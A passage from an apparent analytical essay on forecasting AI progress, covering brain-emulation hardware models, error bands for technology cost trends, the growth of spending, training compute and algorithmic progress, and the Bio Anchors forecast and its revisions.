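4. Find the year, if there is one, in which the budget buys the required computing on that curve.
5. Draw the year in which serious research on brain scanning starts, within the next 30 years, and then the time that the scanning and the neuroscience take. Scanning takes about ten years on average, and the neuroscience is much more uncertain.
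6. Take the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

The third step makes the growth rate uncertain and includes a ceiling, which neither of the 2008 trends had. Sandberg repeated the exercise with another data set, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and with plain exponentials instead of S-curves:

| Computing per dollar | Runs that never get enough hardware | Median date in the other runs | Middle half of those dates |
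|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Plain exponential | none | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

Emulation fails in half of all runs that use the Nordhaus data, yet this version has the earliest median date, because the medians include only the runs that succeed. A lower ceiling probably removes many of the runs in which emulation would have come late, so the remaining successes come earlier on average. When failures are counted as well, the main version does not reach an even chance of emulation until some time between 2064 and 2080, and the Nordhaus version never reaches one.

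The plain exponential gives much later dates because it follows the slow average growth of the whole historical record. An S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000 and then level off. Forecasters therefore cannot determine from the data whether to expect fast growth that eventually ends or slow growth that continues, and the choice moves the median date by half a century.

The data constrain the height of the ceiling even less. In the main version, the 90% range for the computing that a dollar buys in 2100 runs from $1.3 \times 10^9$ to $3.0 \times 10^{46}$ MIPS, a factor of more than $10^{37}$. The top of that range is physically absurd. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about $10^{50}$ bits per second for a kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

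By contrast, the model's budget assumption is too pessimistic, because spending never exceeds a billion dollars in any year, however rich the world becomes. Sandberg acknowledges that a physical limit need not imply a minimum price per operation, because a rich enough civilisation could afford vast amounts of hardware. Some of the 20% of runs that "never" succeed would succeed late if budgets grew with the economy. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and says that readers should be very sceptical of its predictions.

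Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. So even though emulation needs a great deal of computing, a modest slowdown in chips would leave the date unchanged in many runs. Emulation is only one possible route to human-level AI, and probably a demanding one, so these dates are not forecasts for human-level AI in general.

### How wrong trend forecasts usually are

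Sandberg's range depends heavily on the curve he chose. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is more empirical. It measures how far past trend forecasts missed and uses those errors to calculate error bands for new forecasts.

They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, or average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. If $\mu = -0.5$, the cost falls by about 39% in a typical year. Forecasters more often draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each deviation from it as temporary. In a random walk the shocks are permanent, so after a year in which the cost falls less than usual, the next forecast starts from the higher cost and doesn't assume a return to the old line.

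Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead. With $\hat{K}$ for the estimated size of the shocks, the expected squared error in the predicted logarithm is

$$\hat{K}^2 \cdot \frac{m-1}{m-3} \cdot A, \quad \text{where } A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from estimating the drift from limited data. This second term grows faster and exceeds the first once $\tau > m$, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the length of the data, a wrong drift estimate contributes more error than future shocks do. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well.

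For a forecast 20 years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 14 times $\hat{K}$ when the forecast is based on five yearly changes, 6.7 times with twenty, and 4.5 times even with unlimited data. With only three changes, the expected squared error is infinite. Epoch AI's price-performance series from early 2023 to the end of 2025 contains about three changes if counted yearly.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

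The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks are not independent, and that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter $\theta$ that carries part of each year's shock into the next, and found that $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors well over the whole 20 years. Estimating $\theta$ separately for each technology gave a much lower average of about 0.25. The series were too short to explain the discrepancy, and Farmer and Lafond could not say whether their model has the right form.

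They also found that at long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that the evidence is thin because few series are long enough. The bias is consistent with some of the technologies slowing down.

Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. They dropped 13 technologies that did not clearly improve over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so leaving out those that didn't removes some of the cases in which a promising trend failed.

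Forecasters can also predict cost from production experience instead of from the calendar. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore little protection against a change in the trend, such as a slowdown.

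### From an error band to a range of dates

The data include the transistor, whose cost fell over 38 years by an average of 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, halving every 17 months. Its yearly shocks were 0.24, which is unusually steady for a technology that improved so fast. Faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks, and the straight line Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship would give 0.40 for the transistor.

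For a forecaster at the end of that series, a millionfold fall in cost is a change of $-13.8$ in the logarithm, so the central estimate is $13.8/0.50$, or about 28 years. With $\theta$ included, and with $A$ as defined above, the variance of the forecast is

$$\frac{\hat{K}^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)A - 2\theta\right].$$

With 37 yearly changes and $\theta = 0.63$, the standard deviation after 28 years is 2.3. Two standard deviations, which cover about 95% of outcomes, are 4.5 on the logarithmic scale, so the cost could be up to about 90 times higher or lower than the forecast.

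To turn this into dates, the forecaster finds the years in which the edges of the band reach the requirement:

| Part of the band | Earliest | Central | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation (about two-thirds of outcomes) | 24 years | 28 years | 33 years |
| Two standard deviations (about 95% of outcomes) | 20 years | 28 years | 40 years |

The range of 20 to 40 years extends 12 years after the central estimate but only 8 years before it. Because the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate, lowering the rate by a given amount delays the date more than raising it by the same amount advances it. The range is still quite narrow for a forecast this long, and it assumes that the forecaster knows the requirement exactly.

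### Why the band leaves out a ceiling

The band covers variation seen in the data, such as good and bad years, and uncertainty about the average. It does not cover a physical ceiling, because the drift in the model is constant. If the cost falls by 0.50 a year on average forever, it will eventually meet any requirement. The transistor's drift is so large compared with its uncertainty that the model gives practically no chance that the requirement is never met, compared with 20% or 51% in Sandberg's model.

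A longer data series does not fix this. On an S-curve, computing that has reached one hundredth of its ceiling still grows 99% as fast as it did at the start, and no statistical test could detect that one percent difference among yearly shocks of 0.24. If computing initially doubles every 18 months, it goes from one hundredth of the ceiling to one half in ten years, by which time the growth rate has halved. A forecaster who waits for the data to show a ceiling would get only a few years' warning.

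Trends sometimes break in ways to which the model assigns a very low probability. Memory chips are in the same data set, with a drift of $-0.45$ a year and large shocks of 0.38. With those figures, the model predicts a 90-fold fall in cost over ten years and gives about a one percent chance of no fall at all. Dayo and colleagues found that the cost per byte of this memory has been flat for over a decade.

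A break also makes it hard to choose how much data to use. Farmer and Lafond got the smallest errors with 16 years of data, the longest history they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This is what one would expect if drifts stay constant. Suppose a forecaster adds ten flat years to the memory series. The full series still gives an average fall of 30% a year, while the last ten years give none. The formula provides no way to choose between these rates, so the forecaster must first judge whether the old rate still applies. That requires knowledge of the technology, such as how hard it is to etch ever narrower capacitors.

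Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they did not model such breaks explicitly, but point out that their data contain several, which count towards the measured errors. This is a good reason to trust the bands for typical technologies over 20 years or less. It is a much weaker reason when physicists have already identified a limit for the technology, because the average record of 53 technologies doesn't show how close that limit is.

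The energy limit that Ho and colleagues calculated gives a rough ceiling for computing. If chips were free and circuits were the most efficient conventional ones, a dollar would buy about 2,200 times as much computing as in 2023. A thousandfold requirement is below that ceiling, and an S-curve with that ceiling would delay it by less than one doubling time. A millionfold requirement is about 450 times above the ceiling. The transistor's history gives a wait of 20 to 40 years for that requirement, but the energy limit gives no date unless electricity becomes far cheaper or engineers find a way to build computers that recover the energy they use.

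## Spending and better algorithms in place of cheaper chips

AI developers can train larger models without waiting for cheaper chips by buying more chips, running them for longer, or finding algorithms that need less computing. In recent years these substitutes have contributed far more to AI progress than gains in chip price-performance, so a stop in chip progress would have slowed AI only moderately. But spending can't keep growing at its recent rate, and once it slows, progress will depend on cheaper chips much more than it does now.

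### Four sources of growth

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Ignoring the time that chips sit idle, it is the product of four factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = H \times P \times L \times A.$$

$H$ is the dollar value of the hardware a developer uses at once, $P$ is price-performance, $L$ is the length of the training run, and $A$ is the gain from better algorithms.

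Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. That cost depends both on how many chips a developer uses and on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, which leaves growth of about 2.5-fold in the hardware used at once. It puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year, with an interval of two- to sixfold. With the 49% growth in price-performance given earlier, this makes:

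| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 33% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 12% |
| Better price-performance | 1.49 times | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 40% |
| All together | 15.6 times | 100% |

The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from logarithms. Together, the first three give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, although the estimates cover slightly different periods. The algorithmic rate is the least certain number in the table. Effective compute would grow 10-fold a year at the low end of that rate's interval and 31-fold at the high end. Forethought uses a figure of about tenfold.

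If price-performance had not improved while everything else grew as before, effective compute would have grown 10.5-fold a year, which is 85% of the actual rate on a logarithmic scale. The equivalent share for training compute alone, which excludes gains from algorithms, is 76%.

The millionfold increase that takes 30 years at one doubling every 18 months comes much sooner at recent rates of growth in effective compute:

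| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Wait for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 15.6 times | 5.0 years |
| Everything except price-performance | 10.5 times | 5.9 years |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 4.5 times | 9.2 years |
| Algorithms alone | 3 times | 12.6 years |

Losing the gains in price-performance adds less than a year, while losing the growth in spending and in the length of training runs adds more than four. The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because they assume that algorithms would improve just as fast even if researchers had less computing for their experiments.

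### Why training runs will stop getting longer

A developer who starts a long run is largely committed to the chips and algorithms available at the start, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$. A run of length $L$ then produces effective compute in proportion to

$$L\,e^{-gL},$$

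which is greatest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips become 1.35 times more cost-effective, its longer-run rate. This gives $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.40$ and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. It expects the largest runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

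After that, training compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, unless developers added chips faster. If chips stopped improving, the best length for a training run would rise to about 11 months, because developers would lose less by starting early. Longer runs would offset a small part of the lost chip progress, but only once.

### How long spending can keep growing

Total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of American output. The companies that run the largest data centres have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew at that rate, it would equal a tenth of today's world output by about 2031 and all of it by about 2035.

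OpenAI and Anthropic could expand faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the two had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20 percent share and the world's total kept growing at these different rates, the two would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its investment in AI every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

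Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly. A constant yearly budget still adds chips to the existing stock, newer chips are better, and developers can keep training new models with the computing they have.

Spending was still accelerating in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four planned to invest $720–740 billion for the year. Much of this money no longer comes from current earnings. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing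 these results.

Forecasts for spending in 2027 are higher again, but they imply slower growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolates to more than $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion. Even that is only about 60% above the plans for 2026.

Companies can borrow when their revenue doesn't cover their spending on compute, and so far lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. The largest group of lenders with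 Broadcom's support accepted 5.75% interest, while lenders without it, who are also repaid last, demanded 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This seems right for the next year or two, but the case is weaker evidence about 2030, because suppliers can guarantee only so much debt and the analysis predates the poor reception of the third-quarter results.

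### Lead times

Money also takes longer to turn into computing as the sums grow. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using its results, for investments of different sizes:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
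| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho think investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows the returns and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. Longer lead times delay each of these decisions.

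Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, they get 2035. The table alone doesn't readily justify this five-year delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, which would add only about two years. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate along the way. Edelman and Ho also mention eight months per tenfold increase and consider four months plausible, so their case for a slowdown is stronger than their case for 2035.

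They give several reasons why they might be wrong. The company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas such projects usually take a year or two. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better benchmarks might also help investors predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it.

A year later, spending had sped up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of findings updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. This doesn't refute the argument, because OpenAI's spending was only then reaching the level at which its suppliers need new factories. Sales of AI chips, measured by total computing power, grew only about 2.5-fold a year after 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

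### Plans up to 2030

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its planned spending on compute. In February 2026, it told investors the figure was about $600 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). In July, Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026) described an increase to $750 billion by 2030, and a company presentation from the same month gives $856 billion. In that presentation, as summarised in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), OpenAI forecasts that revenue will grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Total revenue over those years would be $840 billion, slightly less than the planned spending on compute alone.

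OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, spending has to grow by an average of about 65% a year after 2026. If it doubles in 2027, it can grow by only about 50% a year after that. So even the raised plan includes a sharp slowdown in spending growth towards the end of the decade.

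The contracts behind the plan imply a sharper slowdown in spending growth. Bernstein analysts estimate that spending under OpenAI's disclosed agreements will total $614 billion up to 2030 and peak at $184 billion a year in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Going from $50 billion to $184 billion in five years requires growth of about 30% a year. OpenAI may well sign more contracts, but delays and cancellations could reduce the total.

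Not every company expects to slow down so soon. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and more than triple that, $278 billion, in 2027. Few companies could triple their spending again from that level.

Price-performance now provides about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and its share rises as spending growth slows. If spending grew by 50% a year and price-performance by 49%, each would provide half. If spending grew only as fast as the world economy, at around 3% a year, price-performance would provide more than 90%. If chips stopped improving, AI progress would therefore slow far more in the 2030s than it would have in the early 2020s, unless better algorithms could make up the difference.

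### A model that ties algorithms to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that better algorithms can't make up for slower growth in computing, because algorithmic progress itself depends on computing. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI-testing organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

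Their first equation makes the time horizon $Y$ a function of effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC),$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is again the gain from algorithms. If $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and $g$ stands for a growth rate, then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A).$$

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which take an amount $E$ of computing, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better:

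$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Faster growth in experiments pushes this ratio up, while better algorithms push it down. The two balance when $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, so in the long run

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Training and experiments are both part of a company's research compute. If both grow at the same rate as the total, $g$, the equations combine into

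$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that $\varepsilon$ was also constant. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth would then halve horizon growth, because algorithmic progress would slow too.

### The test and the forecast

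Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\varepsilon$ is constant. They needed models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms, so they compared models within each of two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and at the same slope for both families.

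A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, explaining 90.6% of the variation left after removing the average of each combination of model family and benchmark. The points levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training performance, which raised the share explained to 94.9%. The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long.

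The test supports only part of the theory, because comparing models with identical algorithms can show how compute affects the horizon but not where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, since it covers only two model families and still shows some levelling off.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach one-month tasks seven years later than under the old trend.

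The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons start shorter, so more of the growth still needed falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues also let $\varepsilon$ fall as compute rises, which fits the levelling off better. The delay for one-week tasks then grows from two years to seven, so their main forecast underestimates the delay if returns to compute are diminishing.

### Problems with the model

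The spending figures are already out of date, because OpenAI's plan has grown to $856 billion since *The Information* ran a headline in September 2025 about a "$350 billion computing cost problem". The larger plan should bring the projected dates forward, but it doesn't remove the slowdown. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon both doubled about every seven months. If spending grows by 50% a year in the late 2020s and price-performance by 49%, compute will double about every ten months, and in their model time horizons will too. With the same spending growth but no improvement in price-performance, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

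More seriously, time horizons had already stopped following the old trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post based on METR's data, gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019 but four months since 2024. AI systems would manage one-month programming tasks by the end of 2029 at the long-run rate, or by the end of 2027 at the recent rate.

The model could explain this only if compute growth had also sped up, from about 3.3-fold to eightfold a year. It sped up much less than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. For that growth of about fourfold a year, the model predicts a doubling time of six months. These totals include the computing OpenAI uses to serve customers, so its research compute may have grown at a different rate.

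The largest training runs don't show an acceleration either. Epoch AI's fivefold trend has held since 2020, although Epoch has limited data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. Before GPT-5, each new GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this pattern would have required about $10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-5's initial training, and reports that OpenAI broke with the pattern.

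The most likely explanation is a change in training methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. That is a large algorithmic gain without a matching increase in compute. It may have been a one-time gain, in which case progress could again track compute over a longer period. But it shows that progress is not reliably proportional to compute over two or three years, which is as far ahead as many current forecasts go.

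Whitfill and colleagues also exclude a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, because their equation for algorithmic progress includes computing but not researchers. In an appendix they add human researchers and give them about two-thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mainly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, research labour could grow much faster than that, and the result would no longer hold.

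### Whether algorithms need more compute

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* describes three possible sources of algorithmic progress. Researchers may have theoretical insights that work on any machine. They may find methods that become useful only with more hardware. Or they may find better algorithms by testing many candidates, which takes a lot of computing.

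Algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in fields as different as chess and mathematical optimisation. Insight alone doesn't explain this, but similar rates would be expected if hardware drives algorithmic progress, through large-scale methods or through experiments. This evidence is suggestive at best, and Epoch AI accepts the conclusion only tentatively.

How companies use their compute is better evidence. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. A company would be unlikely to use so much compute for experiments if its researchers could find equally good algorithms just by thinking.

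Some improvements do work without large machines. In a small experiment, Epoch AI added three of them to a language model: LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, RoPE, which encodes the order of words, and FlashAttention, which moves data around a chip more efficiently. Together they let the model predict text as accurately with about 3.5 times less computing. Researchers published the three between 2016 and 2022, but at the recent rate of threefold a year, this gain equals little more than one year of algorithmic progress. Other improvements of this kind exist, but the result suggests that such methods alone could not have sustained that rate.

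No one knows that rate precisely either. Whitfill and colleagues used their slope to estimate it from time horizons and got 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Under their equation, if compute stopped growing completely, $E$ would be fixed and $A^{\beta}$ would rise by the same amount every year. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and algorithms are improving at a rate equivalent to 3.5-fold a year when compute stops growing. Ten years later they would be about 13 times better, compared with more than 250,000 times better if progress had stayed exponential. Algorithms would keep improving, but too slowly to make up for the missing hardware for long.

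### Progress with a tenth of the compute

A developer that lost nine-tenths of its computing power would have as much left as the same money would have bought if chip price-performance had stopped improving about six years earlier.

Progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, because the developer keeps its trained models and its researchers go on finding better algorithms, which make each remaining operation more valuable. However, a better algorithm can't improve the results of computing that the developer has already used, so algorithmic progress doesn't immediately produce better models.

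A simple model combines these effects. Suppose the cut reduces research effort by a factor of $\rho$, and progress as a whole becomes $N$ times slower. To reach a given level of capability with a tenth of the training compute, the developer needs algorithms that are $10/N$ times better than it would have needed otherwise. If ideas get harder to find as they do in the equation above, this makes further progress harder by a factor of $(10/N)^{\beta}$. The total slowdown is therefore

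$$N = \rho\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \quad \text{or} \quad N = \left(\rho \cdot 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

If ideas become only slightly harder to find, $\beta$ is close to zero and $N$ is close to $\rho$. If they become harder to find very quickly, $N$ approaches 10. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that $\rho$ is about 2.5, which would make progress 5 times slower if $\beta = 1$ and 6.3 times slower if $\beta = 2$.

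Simulations with the AI Futures Model, which represents how AI systems gradually take over AI research, give similar results. In the median case, progress is about six times slower after a tenfold cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate falls to about five if the cut comes two years before AI systems can do all of a company's programming. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms are currently improving. The surveys also asked researchers to judge a situation few have experienced.

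The same model can estimate what happens if compute stops growing but doesn't shrink. Under one contributor's assumptions, AI systems fully automate programming in 2030 if compute grows as expected. If growth stops at the start of 2027, they do so in 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year, because developers would already have most of the compute they need.

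## How the Bio Anchors forecast was made and corrected

The Bio Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, combined cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms more explicitly than most forecasts. Cotra estimated the computing needed to run a human-level system and also to train one, which was the main thing the early forecasts had left out. Her median date was 2052. By 2025, other forecasters had used a descendant of her model to bring the date forward to 2030. The largest correction was to a growth rate rather than to an assumption about the brain.

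### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who explains the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thinks such a system would probably have to be about as intelligent as a person. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI as one very large model. She suspected that it might come from many interacting projects, but she used the single-model forecast as a central estimate because she saw reasons it could be too late and other reasons it could be too early.

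She started from Carlsmith's figure of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold, to allow for AI designs being less efficient than nature's. A neural network contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training. If each parameter accounts for about 10 FLOP, a network running at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s has $10^{15}$ of them, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. From the results of earlier machine-learning projects, Cotra estimated that training such a network would take roughly

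$$H \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}.$$

$H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each equal to the data a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked immediately, so $H$ can be close to one. When a model learns to run a company, the results might take years. Cotra considered $H$ the largest uncertainty in the report and used three ranges for it, each a thousand times higher than the last.

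She added three estimates that do not depend on these ranges. For the first, she multiplied the brain's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s by the roughly $10^9$ seconds of growing up, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-3 had already taken nearly that much, so she raised the figure considerably. The second counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since neurons first evolved:

$$10^{16} \text{ seconds} \times 10^{20} \text{ animals} \times 10^{5} \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}.$$

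This treats the average animal as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The third estimate takes its parameter count, about $7.5 \times 10^8$, from the human genome and combines it with a very long horizon.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
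| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI and the weights from Alexander. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the shortest and longest horizons, but the overall median falls within the medium-horizon anchor either way. The middle of that anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the $10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

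### When somebody could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so a training run of $10^{33}$ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra forecast three trends that would bring the cost within reach:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, which takes about 50 years.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
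- The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

On these assumptions, computing is 256 times cheaper by 2040, and the largest budget is about $180 billion, which buys $4.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. If algorithms also improve 256-fold, a task that took $10^{33}$ FLOP in 2020 takes $3.9 \times 10^{30}$, so it becomes affordable in about 2040. A requirement 30 times higher, in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, would become affordable about four years later if all three trends continued. Cotra's limits on budgets and algorithmic gains help explain why the full model's median is later than that.

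Her full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or another unforeseen bottleneck could delay it, and underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would by then have found other routes to it.

### Four dates in five years

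Cotra changed her own median to 2040 in 2022. A year later, Tom Davidson published a model that added a feedback loop, in which each further advance takes less time as AI takes over more of AI research. According to Alexander's account, which the archive page *Bio Anchors* reproduces, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to AI that can automate all of them. His model moved the median to 2043.

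In 2025, John Crox compared both models' assumptions with growth rates Epoch AI had measured since 2020. When he put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. Alexander reviewed the whole series in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

| Forecast | Median date | Years ahead | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 32 | – |
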